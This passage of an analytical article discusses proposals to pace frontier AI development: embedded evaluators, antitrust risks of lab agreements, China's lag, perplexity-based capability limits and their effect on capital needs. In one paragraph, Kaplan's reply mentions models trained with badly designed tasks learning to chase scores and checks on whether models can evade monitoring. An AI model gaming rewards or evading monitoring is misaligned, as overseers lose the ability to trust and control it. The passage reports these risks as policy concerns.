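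Anthropic has given up money for its principles in other cases, such as when it lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers can see and reward a refusal like that, but nobody outside the company can see a decision to train more slowly. If so, market pressure will protect caution that is visible to customers and weaken caution that isn't.

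Amodei replies that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The best public example is the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised first and Altman promised soon afterwards.

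He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the race to the top works to some extent for companies that do not lead. Mowshowitz thinks the second concession undermines the strategy, since a company in second place could set an example without pushing the frontier as hard. The disagreement depends on how much influence a laboratory loses by trailing slightly, which nobody has measured. The answer also affects how much capital a laboratory needs, because staying six months behind costs a small fraction of what leading does.

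### Merging, pacing and the law

OpenAI planned for a race before it had investors. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to building AGI, and to start assisting it. In 2019 it went further and offered to merge with such an organisation, at its investors' expense if necessary. A merger would remove the dilemma between the two organisations by making them one. But OpenAI would first have to judge the rival trustworthy, and other laboratories would still be racing. The promise would also be much harder to keep now that investors hold ordinary shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

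Amodei's September essay proposes three steps instead. First, companies would host embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that pacing has to be industry-wide, and the six-week delay is a small exception. In November Amodei also outlined a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models they judged too risky.

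The evaluators are meant to let laboratories see whether others are cheating, which a truce requires. Karpf doubts they can. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, have legal authority. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A slowdown does tend to favor whoever is ahead, because it preserves the existing order.

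Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Within a week of Amodei's warning, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to AP. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

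Any agreement between laboratories not to race creates a legal problem. It saves each laboratory the cost of racing, but customers get slower improvements because competitors have agreed to them, much as they would under a cartel. Public safety is the argument for treating the agreement differently, but companies that profit from it are poorly placed to judge that argument. This favours a limit set by law over one that the companies negotiate in private.

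China limits how much time an agreement could provide. According to Mathur, Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so if every American laboratory stopped, the lead would last about that long. That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would keep the lead by restricting chip exports and preventing model theft. The lead might last longer than the lag implies, since Chinese laboratories copy American methods and train on American models' answers. Mowshowitz doubts that they would advance the state of the art much on their own.

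### Agreeing on a limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to define a limit on AI models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and its logarithm is the loss in the scaling laws. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own test data. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants laboratories to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

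On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned this into a general proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how far AI may exceed people, and the limits could change as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious laboratories do not lose out to less cautious ones, and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules. As a first step, it published its perplexity figures, which competitors can use. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would check.

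Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the loss figures for Claude models and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that loss is not enough, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores. IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

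| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and a delay before a laboratory uses a new model to build the next. These objections are serious if perplexity is the only limit, but weaker against OpenAI's actual proposal, which would use it alongside other evaluations.

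Compute would be easier to check than perplexity, since outsiders can count chips and data centres, but a limit on compute would not account for better methods. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, making this point in a personal comment. Much of the recent speed-up in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

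### What a limit would do to the need for capital

The two kinds of limit would affect costs very differently. Suppose a leading pre-training run costs $1 billion today, and that methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

| Limit on the largest run | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 billion | $11 billion |
| Fixed compute | $670 million | $450 million |
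| Fixed perplexity | $220 million | $50 million |

If the limit is a fixed perplexity rather than a fixed amount of compute, the run needed to reach it gets cheaper as methods improve as well as when chips get cheaper. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget and no increase in funding would then reach the same point in about a year and a half. It would no longer need exponentially growing funds to keep up in pre-training, so the third premise of the argument for capital would fail there.

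The rest of the budget would shrink much less. Post-training may already take more than half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a limit on perplexity alone would not affect it. Laboratories would also want chips ready for when the limit moved, so they would keep ordering data centres in advance. Serving customers would cost as much as before, or more if laboratories moved chips from training to serving.

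A shared limit would protect revenue by removing much of the disadvantage a company faces if it pauses alone. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so if it paused alone, customers could leave for newer ones elsewhere. If everyone slowed down, an older model would keep its value for longer. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

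But investors would probably offer less money too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a calculation by the research firm PitchBook that Anthropic's spring 2026 valuation made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter pace. If a limit slowed that growth, Anthropic's shares would be worth less, so selling new ones would raise less, but the company would still owe what it had already promised to pay for computing.
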